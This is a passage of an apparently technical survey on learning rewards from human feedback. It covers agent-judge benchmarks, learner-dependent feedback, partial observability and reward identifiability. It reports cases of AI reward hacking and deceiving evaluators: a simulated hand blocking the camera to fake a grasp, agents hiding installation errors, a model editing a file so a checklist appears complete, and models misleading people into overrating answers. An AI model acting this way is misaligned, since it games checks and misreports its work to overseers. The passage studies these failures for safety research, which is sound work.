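The running summary in these models may record a fact about the world that the state leaves out, such as whether the agent has the key, or it may record how watching has affected the judge. Early and colleagues mention two such effects. In anchoring, a first impression influences later judgements. Under the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mainly for its most intense moment and its ending.

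*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models the second possibility. At each step the judge has an internal state u, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that a text is making progress, and the reward is r(s, u, a). The agent never observes u. In the version the paper analyses in detail, u is a fixed but unknown function of the history, so the reward is also a function of the history. The paper shows that a learner restricted to policies without memory can keep falling short of the best policy by a constant amount per episode, however long it trains.

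It may be undesirable for an agent to learn how a judge's moods affect their ratings. Suppose the office manager follows the peak-end rule. A reward model with a memory could learn that a sloppy evening with a spectacular finish gets a good mark, and the robot would then save its effort for the last ten minutes. A one-step reward couldn't represent this habit, so the cruder model would be safer in this respect. The comparisons alone don't reveal which effects of the past the manager would endorse on reflection.

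### A chatbot's answer as a history

Language models are normally graded on the whole record. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. Every token stays in the text, so the state is also the history.

A typical reward model takes the prompt x and the complete response y, and outputs a number R(x, y) after the last token. Earlier tokens receive no reward, although some methods also collect judgements on intermediate steps. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with R(x, y) in place of the sum. R(x, y) is a history reward over tokens, or equivalently a Markov reward on a state that includes the full history. The footnote's suggestion has become standard practice here, with transformers in place of recurrent networks.

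Suppose judges want a two-sentence answer to have one sentence arguing for a proposal and one arguing against it. Call these sentences A and B. Grading each sentence separately and adding the grades fails to capture this preference, for the reasons above. A model that scores the complete answer can capture it by giving 3 to AB and BA and 0 to AA and BB.

A chat response is unusually easy to treat this way because the text is everything the model did. But the text doesn't show whether its claims are true or what the user did with them. When a language model operates other software, much more of what matters happens outside the text.

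### Grading an agent's whole run

*CUARewardBench* (2025) defines a computer-using agent's run as the user's instruction followed by every screenshot, the agent's stated reasoning and its actions, up to the final screen. A reward model that takes the whole run as input gives a reward over the full history. Several groups have since measured how well existing models grade such runs.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure after viewing every screenshot, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used text-only runs in which an agent calls software tools, and asked models to pick the better of two runs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory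 Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) includes a similar test with pairs of robot trajectories.

| Test | What the judge decides | Best accuracy | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, all runs | Success or failure | 89.7% | 57%, by always answering "failure" |
| Sun and colleagues, hard runs | Success or failure | 69.7% | 70%, by always answering "failure" |
| Wang and colleagues | The better of two runs | 70.0% | 50% |
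| *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* | The better of two trajectories | 65.0% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best judge in the first two rows. Its 89.7% is close to the 90% that Sun and colleagues describe as a common working threshold for training. The hard set consists mostly of runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, so the low figure there is a poor guide to performance on ordinary runs. It is more relevant to training, because an agent under optimisation pressure is likely to find failures that look like successes. The robot test used small or older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

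In two thirds of the errors in *OSReward*, the judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. By default, the judges received only the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. So the judges used the history, but they relied heavily on the part the agent had written. This makes it hard for them to catch a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success, and training on their rewards could teach an agent to make such claims.

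The mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe are more surprising, because they concern the facts that a designer would want a history reward to capture. A model can evidently be given the whole history and still fail to take the relevant parts into account. When a user changes the request halfway through, weak judges often credit the agent for completing the original plan. After many helpful turns, judges often overlook a safety violation at the end. They also tend to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeats the same failed call. Accuracy drops sharply on inputs longer than about 32,000 tokens, where several judges do worse than chance.

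These percentages call for caution because a panel of language models supplied the reference answers for Wang and colleagues' test, with human checks on a sample, and the researchers deliberately included bad runs that resemble good ones. Hand-written checks aren't a reliable standard either. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports a test on about a thousand computer-use runs, in which people re-examined every case where a rule-based check and a model judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict was which, they sided with the model more often.

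Even a fairly accurate judge is a noisy source of reward. When Sun and colleagues had the same judge evaluate the same runs again, with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. Taking the majority vote of the three best judges improved on the best single judge by only about a point, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

All the models so far assume that a given record deserves the same grade, whoever produced it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback from −50 (a harsh punishment) to 50 (a generous reward).

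The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour, so the first step was identical for everyone. The average feedback on that step was 9.8 from people whose dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had already taken the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route. On average, people rewarded the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

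No fixed reward on the step can reproduce this, and neither can a fixed reward on the history of that round, because the same record receives both praise and blame. MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback as an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the return the agent can expect after taking action a, and V is what it can expect from its current policy. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. Taking the middle route earns feedback of 5 from a robot's trainer if the robot usually takes the worst route, and −5 if it usually takes the best one. The goal hasn't changed. The trainer is grading progress towards it, so feedback of this kind doesn't show that people hold policy-level objectives in the sense of the previous section.

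A system that treats such feedback as an ordinary reward learns the wrong thing, because praise for a good action fades as the agent adopts it, and a reward model would then lower its estimate of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead uses each piece of feedback directly to make the latest action more or less likely. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) contrasts COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that assumes feedback doesn't depend on the learner. It reports that whether such algorithms converge depends critically on whether the trainer gives feedback in the way the algorithm assumes.

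The participants in the dog experiment rated single steps. Comparisons of clips may be less vulnerable to the trainer's expectations, which cancel out if both clips start from the same situation. But Christiano and colleagues' clips generally started in different states. Suppose the office robot usually earns 2 in the kitchen and 9 in the hall, and the manager compares a kitchen clip worth 4 with a hall clip worth 8. A manager who judges by improvement prefers the kitchen clip, because it is 2 above the usual level and the hall clip is 1 below. Once the robot usually earns 6 in the kitchen, the kitchen clip is 2 below the usual level, and the same manager prefers the hall clip.

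## Does a longer record settle what really happened?

Even when the reward function takes a whole evening of images as input, those images can be misleading, just as a single image can, because the camera may have missed what mattered.

### Same record, same reward

In the blue-block room, a robot that waits and then paints produces the same images as the gatherer, N, N, N, B, B. Their records differ if they also include the robot's commands, because one robot pushed blocks while the other waited and painted. The designer can then give a reward of 1 to the gatherer's record and 0 to the painter's.

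The robot's commands don't always show what happened. Suppose the blocks sometimes catch on an open tin of blue paint. The tin tips over, the paint runs into the corner, and the blocks stay in the middle of the room. The robot sends the same commands as on a successful evening, and its crude camera produces the same five images.

Let h(τ) be the record left by a course of events τ. If two courses of events leave the same record, so that h(τ) = h(τ′), then R(h(τ)) = R(h(τ′)) for every reward function R on records, however long the record is. A longer record can distinguish them only if the added part differs between the two.

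An ambiguous record can still lead to the right policy. Suppose the tin tips over on 10% of the evenings when the robot pushes the blocks, and the true score is 1 for blocks in the corner and 0 for a puddle. The designer can give the ambiguous record a reward of 0.9. That reward is wrong for each individual evening, but every policy's average reward equals its average true score, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest average true score.

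This works because the robot chose its commands using only what is in the record. A new policy can make the record more or less common, but it can't change the 10% chance that there was a puddle the record doesn't show. The policy enters the joint probability of τ and h only through the factors π(aₜ | hₜ), which depend on h alone and so cancel in P(τ | h). The designer can therefore set u(h) = E[G(τ) | h], where G is the true return, without knowing which policy the robot will learn.

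The designer needs accurate odds and a complete record for this. If the record contains only images, N, N, N, B, B could also come from the delayed painter, and its meaning depends on how often the robot paints. The same problem returns if the robot knows something that the record lacks, such as readings from a touch sensor that detects the tin. The robot can then seek out the tin whenever spilling paint is easier than moving blocks, and each puddle still earns 0.9.

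A longer record settles what happened if an earlier observation showed the difference. An image from halfway through the evening might show the tin on its side, and a reward computed from the whole record can use that image even though the last one shows only a blue corner.

An extra look can help if the difference is still visible. Suppose taking a close-up lowers the robot's score by 0.05, and after finding a puddle it can mop up and fetch the blocks for a score of 0.8. The robot then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.93 if it looks, compared with 0.9 if it doesn't. But if the designer trusted the distant image and gave that image the full reward of 1, the robot would score higher by not looking.

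Some differences in what happened leave no trace afterward. Once the floor is dry, even a close-up image can't show whether the robot swept before it mopped. Only a record made at the time could show that, and only if a sensor captured it.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post accompanying experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips gave it credit for this.

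The evaluators were already watching video, but they couldn't judge depth, and more video from the same angle would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to estimate how far the hand was from the object.

It also required someone to notice the trick and work out which cue was missing. That is manageable with one hand and one object, but harder when an agent's work fills thousands of lines of logs.

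### What the judge believes happened

Lang and colleagues worked out what training does in such cases. In their model, the agent sees the full state, while the person sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief about what lies behind it. B(s | o) is the probability that the person gives to a sequence of states s after seeing o. The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. The person then values what they saw at the average return under that belief:

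Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with Ĝ in place of the sum of rewards. If the training system wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, it assigns these values to the actual events. With unlimited comparisons and no randomness in the observations, it then favours the policy with the highest average Ĝ. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs and the true average J. The same happens with direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

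Their example of hidden installation errors shows how the two averages can differ. An agent must install graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The person sees only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a successful CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error messages.

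Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that tries the installation with normal logging averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding any errors lowers this to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, and stopping after the drivers gives 1. The agent should therefore try the installation and log any errors.

A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. If the person considers these equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to average 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and training selects it.

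The table adds a second case, in which CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers | True average, 50% success | As judged, 50% suspicion | True average, 10% success | As judged, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

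In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious person values the resulting silent log at −4.4. Training instead selects an attempt that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least shows that the agent hid nothing.

Making the person more or less suspicious wouldn't help, because no level of suspicion makes the agent stop. A hidden failure looks exactly like stopping, and a successful installation looks better, so trying CUDA with errors hidden always appears better than stopping. The agent hides its errors if the person's suspicion is below 5/6 (about 83%) and tries the installation openly if it is above that.

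When success is likely, as in the first case, suspicion above the same threshold does produce the right behaviour. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. The more the person minds hidden failures, the less suspicion is needed to deter the agent from hiding them. Lang and colleagues varied r and the suspicion level in simulated training runs, and the agent switched behaviour at the threshold given by the formula.

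### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the person's valuation exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the opposite case. Averaging each error over everything a policy might do gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures of a policy π relative to a reference policy, which in their analysis is the truly best one:

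- **Deceptive inflation:** π has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better, so both E⁺ and J_obs are higher.
- **Overjustification:** π has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but it is truly worse, so both E⁻ and J are lower.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, which raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5, the difference between the apparent 4.5 and the true 3. The open attempt in the second case is overjustification, which removes an underestimation of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

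Theorem 4.5 covers cases in which training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, while a truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal. If observations contain no randomness, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on the identity

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the left side is larger for the selected policy. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

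"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the person's estimate. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to represent the person's beliefs. The agent can learn deceptive behavior by trial and error, because a hidden failure earns more reward than a visible one.

The theorem also doesn't imply that every overestimate is a problem. In one of the paper's other examples, the best available policy looks better than it is, and training correctly selects it. In another, training selects a bad policy that is better than it looks. Finding in an audit that people overrate an agent is therefore not enough to show that another policy would do better.

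The theorem assumes a particular way of choosing, but Lang and colleagues give an example in which no way of choosing avoids the problem. In a version with the office robot, sweeping crumbs into the bin leaves a bare floor 90% of the time and a visible mess 10% of the time, while sweeping them under the sofa always leaves a bare floor. The manager sees one photograph at the end. If a photograph of a bare floor earns a reward of x and one of a mess earns y, then using the bin averages 0.9x + 0.1y, using the sofa earns x and doing nothing earns y. The bin's average always lies between the other two rewards, so using the bin can't be the only best choice, whatever rule the manager uses to compare photographs.

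A manager who knows that this robot always uses the sofa would not be misled by a bare floor. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the person knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Such a person could calculate the policy's average return without any observations, so they would be grading the policy instead of the record.

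### Correcting for the judge's beliefs

Part of the problem is that the training system misinterprets the feedback. If it were told that the person saw a log that showed no errors and considered a hidden failure 50% likely, it could treat the person's valuation as an average over two outcomes, only one of which happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much a system could learn about the true return if it were given full information about the person's beliefs.

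They write the beliefs as a matrix **B**, with one row for each sequence of observations and one column for each sequence of states. A second matrix, **Γ**, turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence of states. Theorem 5.2 states that unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant and any element of

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

The set im **Γ** contains all the return functions that come from some reward on states. The kernel ker **B** contains the return functions that average to zero under the person's beliefs for every record. Adding a function that is in both sets to the true return changes none of the person's choices, so no amount of feedback can rule out the resulting return function.

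The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Both successes are truly worth 11. If the person considers the two equally likely, the system can infer from their choices only that the two returns average 11. Returns of 15 for success with error messages switched off and 7 for success with normal logging fit those choices equally well. Under these values, and with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors averages 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5, and normal logging averages only 1.5. The agent again learns to hide errors, even though the system has modelled the person's beliefs perfectly.

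In a second example, the ambiguity disappears. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The default settings log only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also print a long confirmation, which the person would rather not read. Success earns a reward of 5, failure earns −1, and the confirmation subtracts 1. With a 50% chance of success, the average reward is 2 with the default settings, 1.5 with the long confirmation and 0 with no attempt.

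A trusting person, who is 90% sure that silence means success, values a silent log at 4.5. The agent is certain to get that value if it doesn't try, so training selects not trying. A person who is only 10% sure values silence at 0.5, and training then selects the long confirmation. But once the system knows the person's beliefs, it can work out the right values. It can get the value of everything else from other records, which leaves success with default settings as the only unknown in the average for a silent log.

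Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of each example. They used a synthetic person whose beliefs they knew exactly, gave the system that person's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences, and fitted one reward per state. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards.

| Example | Chance of success | The person's belief about silence | Standard training selects | Belief-aware training selects | Truly best |
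|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% success | Stop | Default settings | Default settings |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% success | Long confirmation | Default settings | Default settings |

Standard training fails in all four cases, and the correction fixes three. The correction's failure in the first row comes from the ambiguity about successful installations. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correction's success there to luck. The experiment shows that the correction can work when someone supplies the right beliefs, but not that anyone could obtain those beliefs from real people.

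A longer record can sometimes remove the ambiguity even when no single observation can. Lang and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose the office robot sometimes leaves the camera's view, half the time to charge and half the time to dump crumbs in a cupboard. At each step, it returns with probability 0.2 if it is charging and 0.8 if it is dumping. A manager who knows these odds concludes that a one-step absence was dumping with 80% probability, and that a two-step absence was equally likely to be either.

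Let c and d be the values of one step of charging and one of dumping, and let steps in view be worth 0. The manager values the short absence at 0.2c + 0.8d and the longer one at 0.5 × 2c + 0.5 × 2d = c + d. If the comparisons imply values of −0.6 and 0, then c = 1 and d = −1. Nobody saw what the robot was doing, but the lengths of its absences were enough to work out how much the manager minds the dumping. The manager still can't tell what happened on any particular evening, because two absences of the same length look the same.

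### Beliefs about features

A full belief matrix lists, for every possible record, the probability of each sequence of states that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that people don't think this way and that nobody could write such a matrix down. They instead describe a belief as a list of feature strengths, where a feature is a general property of what happened, such as "the hand grasped the ball".

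Each trajectory ξ has true feature strengths λ(ξ), and each observation o has the strengths ε(o) that the person believes are present. If the person values feature i at Rᵢ, then

true return = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ and the person's valuation = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

The values Rᵢ are the same in both sums, so a system with access to ε can use the feedback to find them, then apply them to what really happened.

We can work this through for the robot hand with two features, grasping and closeness. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume in their main analysis that people give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

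| Clip | True strengths (grasp, close) | Believed strengths | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the ball | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 10 |
| The hand blocks the view of the ball | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 10 |
| The hand hovers visibly beside the ball | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |

The last clip shows that closeness is worth 2, so grasping must be worth 8. Blocking the view involves closeness without a grasp, so its true return is 2. The mistaken score of 10 becomes evidence that the person likes grasping.

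Without the last clip, the system can determine only that the two values add up to 10. Grasping could be worth 0 and closeness 10, in which case blocking the camera would be worth as much as holding the ball.

Lang and Forré write the remaining ambiguity as **Λ**(ker **E** ∩ V). The matrix **E** contains the believed strengths for every observation, **Λ** contains the true strengths for every trajectory, and V is the set of feature values the designer considers possible in advance. The ambiguity vanishes if the true strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of believed strengths from the observations (Theorem 2.11). The three clips meet this condition because the beliefs include both (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first two clips alone don't, because no multiple of (1, 1) gives (0, 1).

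If V includes every possible set of values, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Prior knowledge can make up for missing clips. For example, if the designer already knew that closeness alone was worth nothing, a single score of 10 would be enough to determine the value of a grasp.

The people judging need to have seen a wide enough variety of situations and believed they were real, even if they were wrong about some clips. But the system needs accurate information about what really happened to apply the values. In a simulator, it can read the positions of the hand and the ball from the simulator's memory. In a real office, it would need a sensor or a model that can distinguish a real grasp from a fake one. If it has only the ambiguous record, it still gives the same reward to different courses of events that produce the same record.

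### Can anyone specify the beliefs?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their model of people is unrealistic. Real people don't compute expected returns, their choices don't follow the formula exactly, and their beliefs differ. If the correct belief matrix leaves no ambiguity, a slightly wrong one produces only a slightly wrong return function. But this guarantee weakens as the correct matrix gets closer to being ambiguous, because small errors then have larger effects.

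Learning the beliefs from the same feedback doesn't easily solve the problem. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong, who showed that a person's way of choosing can't be learned alongside their values without further assumptions. For example, we can't tell from a high mark alone whether a manager who sees a bare floor believes the crumbs are in the bin or knows they are under the sofa and doesn't care.

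Lang and Forré concede that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, so they relax the requirement. They accept a substitute model if it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The substitute could contain many features that the person never thinks about, as long as a linear translation connects its features to the person's in a way that fits what the person believes about each observation.

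Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build such a substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Interpretability research is somewhat encouraging here, because sparse autoencoders can linearly translate a language model's internal activity into features that people recognise. A larger set of features is more likely to include the ones people use, but it also has more values to determine, so removing the ambiguity takes a wider variety of observations.

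Lang and Forré summarise several experiments in which the underlying problem has appeared. Cloud and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with a synthetic overseer that couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the baseline agent learned to approach the ghost. Denison and colleagues (2024) observed a language model altering a file so that a checklist appeared complete to a synthetic evaluator. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

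The people in Wen and colleagues' study could see the answer or program but lacked the time or skill to assess it. Lang and Forré include this in their framework, because a person's beliefs about a trajectory can be wrong even when they have access to all of it. For example, a reader who can't follow a mathematical proof may believe a false one is correct, even though every step is on the page.

Designers can also try to give the judge better information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements from partial records with a few from full observations, which take more effort to collect. In the CUDA example, inspecting the commands the agent ran would be enough to distinguish hidden failures from skipped installations. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what it did, but this requires a way to get truthful answers about facts the questioner can't check, which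 was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

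## How far do comparisons pin down the reward function?

Even if the judge sees everything that happens and answers as many questions as we like, several reward functions may fit all the answers. The reward function is then only partially identifiable, which is harmless if all the functions that fit lead to the same behaviour.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the changes to a reward function that would leave the data the same under each of several kinds of feedback. Feedback of that kind cannot distinguish the changed function from the original. They assume finitely many states, all of them visible, and unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the learning algorithm expects.

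### Two rewards for the same evening

The most important of these changes is potential shaping, the safe kind of reward shaping from the marathon example. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state where the episode ends. We then add the discounted rise in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state after the step.

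Suppose the office robot starts at its dock and ends its evening in the kitchen. It can go straight there and sweep, or stop at a cupboard on the way to fetch the mop. Rewards are not discounted. The cupboard has a potential of 2, and the dock and kitchen each have a potential of 0.

| | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Dock to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Dock to cupboard | 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 |
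| Cupboard to kitchen | 3 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| **Whole evening, sweeping** | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole evening, mopping** | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Under the original reward function, the robot gets reward for mopping, while under the shaped one it gets reward mostly for reaching the cupboard. The two evenings still have the same returns, because the robot gains the cupboard's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving. In general, shaping changes the return of a whole history by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it can't change the ranking of histories that start in the same state.

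A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers mopping 88% of the time under either reward. We can turn that percentage back into a difference in return:

G₁ − G₂ = ln[P / (1 − P)] = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

We can therefore learn from comparisons of whole evenings that mopping is worth 2 more than sweeping, but not how the mopping evening's return splits between fetching the mop and using it.

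Comparisons of shorter clips can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. If the judge compares only the first step of each evening, the original reward predicts that "dock to kitchen" wins 73% of the time, and the shaped reward predicts that "dock to cupboard" does.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table lists the changes Skalse and colleagues identify for each kind of feedback. A step is impossible if the environment never allows it, and unreachable if the agent can't get to it from any starting state.

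| Feedback | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Noisy behaviour, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole histories | At least potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and any change to unreachable steps |
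| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping; any change to unreachable steps |
| Noise-free comparisons of clips | At least multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and any change to impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Any change to impossible steps |

When comparing whole histories, the shaping potential must be the same at every starting state. Otherwise shaping would change how histories with different starting states compare.

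Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward function than noise-free ones because the judge makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is large, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. A judge who never makes mistakes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

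A noisy judge would prefer playing safe to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9 and about once in 59,900 if it is 11. With unlimited data, we could tell the two prizes apart, but in practice nobody collects that many answers to one question, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons determine differences in reward only across the range of options that people compared.

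The last row of the table also depends on comparing clips of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues' formula was meant for clips of equal length, where adding the same constant to every step changes both sums equally. The constant is harmless if all episodes last equally long. But suppose we add 2 to every step for the robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger. Comparisons of equal-length clips stay the same, but the robot now earns 1 point for every step it stays away. In grid worlds where episodes could end early, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically unless the researchers corrected for this.

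### When the ambiguity matters

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. Shaping lowers every policy's average return by the same amount, so the robot in the mop example learns to fetch the mop with either reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of feedback are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Noise-free comparisons are the main exception, because of cases like the gamble.

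The two rewards can lead to different behaviour once something changes:

- **The ending.** In another office, the cupboard door locks behind the robot and ends its evening there. Going to the cupboard now returns 0 under R and 2 under R′, while sweeping still returns 1. A robot trained on R′ would lock itself in. Shaping requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, and the cupboard's potential no longer meets that condition.
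- **The starting state.** Suppose the manager uses the learned reward to decide where to park the robot overnight. Under R, the best evening returns 3 from either the dock or the cupboard. Under R′, it returns 3 from the dock but only 1 from the cupboard, so the manager would see a reason to prefer the dock that doesn't exist.
- **The discount factor.** With γ = 0.3, mopping returns 0.9 under R, less than sweeping, but 2.3 under R′.

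A new starting state can also let the robot reach steps that it could not reach in training. If it could never enter the storeroom, for example, no comparison included that room, so the learned reward there depends on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

Learning a reward function from behaviour alone leaves a further ambiguity. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall average 2, and so do rewards of −96 and 100. Watching how often a skilled robot takes the lift can't distinguish them. But in a building where the lift always goes to the kitchen, the ride earns 4 under one reward function and −96 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward learned from such data could assign the action any value.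 Comparing histories avoids this problem because each history shows where the lift went.

Adding a second kind of feedback helps if it leaves different aspects of the reward function undetermined than the first does. In a single environment, different kinds of feedback tend to leave similar aspects undetermined, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Do people add up rewards?

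These results assume that people compare clips by their summed reward, not by regret as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes. If V(s) is the most the agent could still earn from state s, and nothing in the environment is random, then

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)].

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts on the verge of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −50 and a scrape gives −1.

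| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will almost always prefer the second, which seems far more likely.

To test the two models, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van lost money for moving, gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

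On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

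The researchers also trained reward functions on these preferences. With small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large ones, both models led to near-optimal driving, although the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving. These results come from one small grid world with rewards that people had just learned. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which may be harder in an unfamiliar task.

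In theory, comparisons based on regret also narrow down the reward function more. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips determine which policies are optimal, even if the judge makes no mistakes. They also determine the constant in the charger example, because a robot that earned points for staying away from the charger would have different best actions and therefore different regrets.

### When the learner misreads the judge

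Most systems still assume that people judge by summed reward, which affects what they learn from people who judge by regret. In the mop example, a person who judges by regret expects a mopped floor when the robot heads for the cupboard. That step has a regret of 0 and going straight to the kitchen has a regret of 2, so the person prefers the cupboard 88% of the time. A system that assumes summed reward then assigns reaching the cupboard a reward 2 higher than sweeping.

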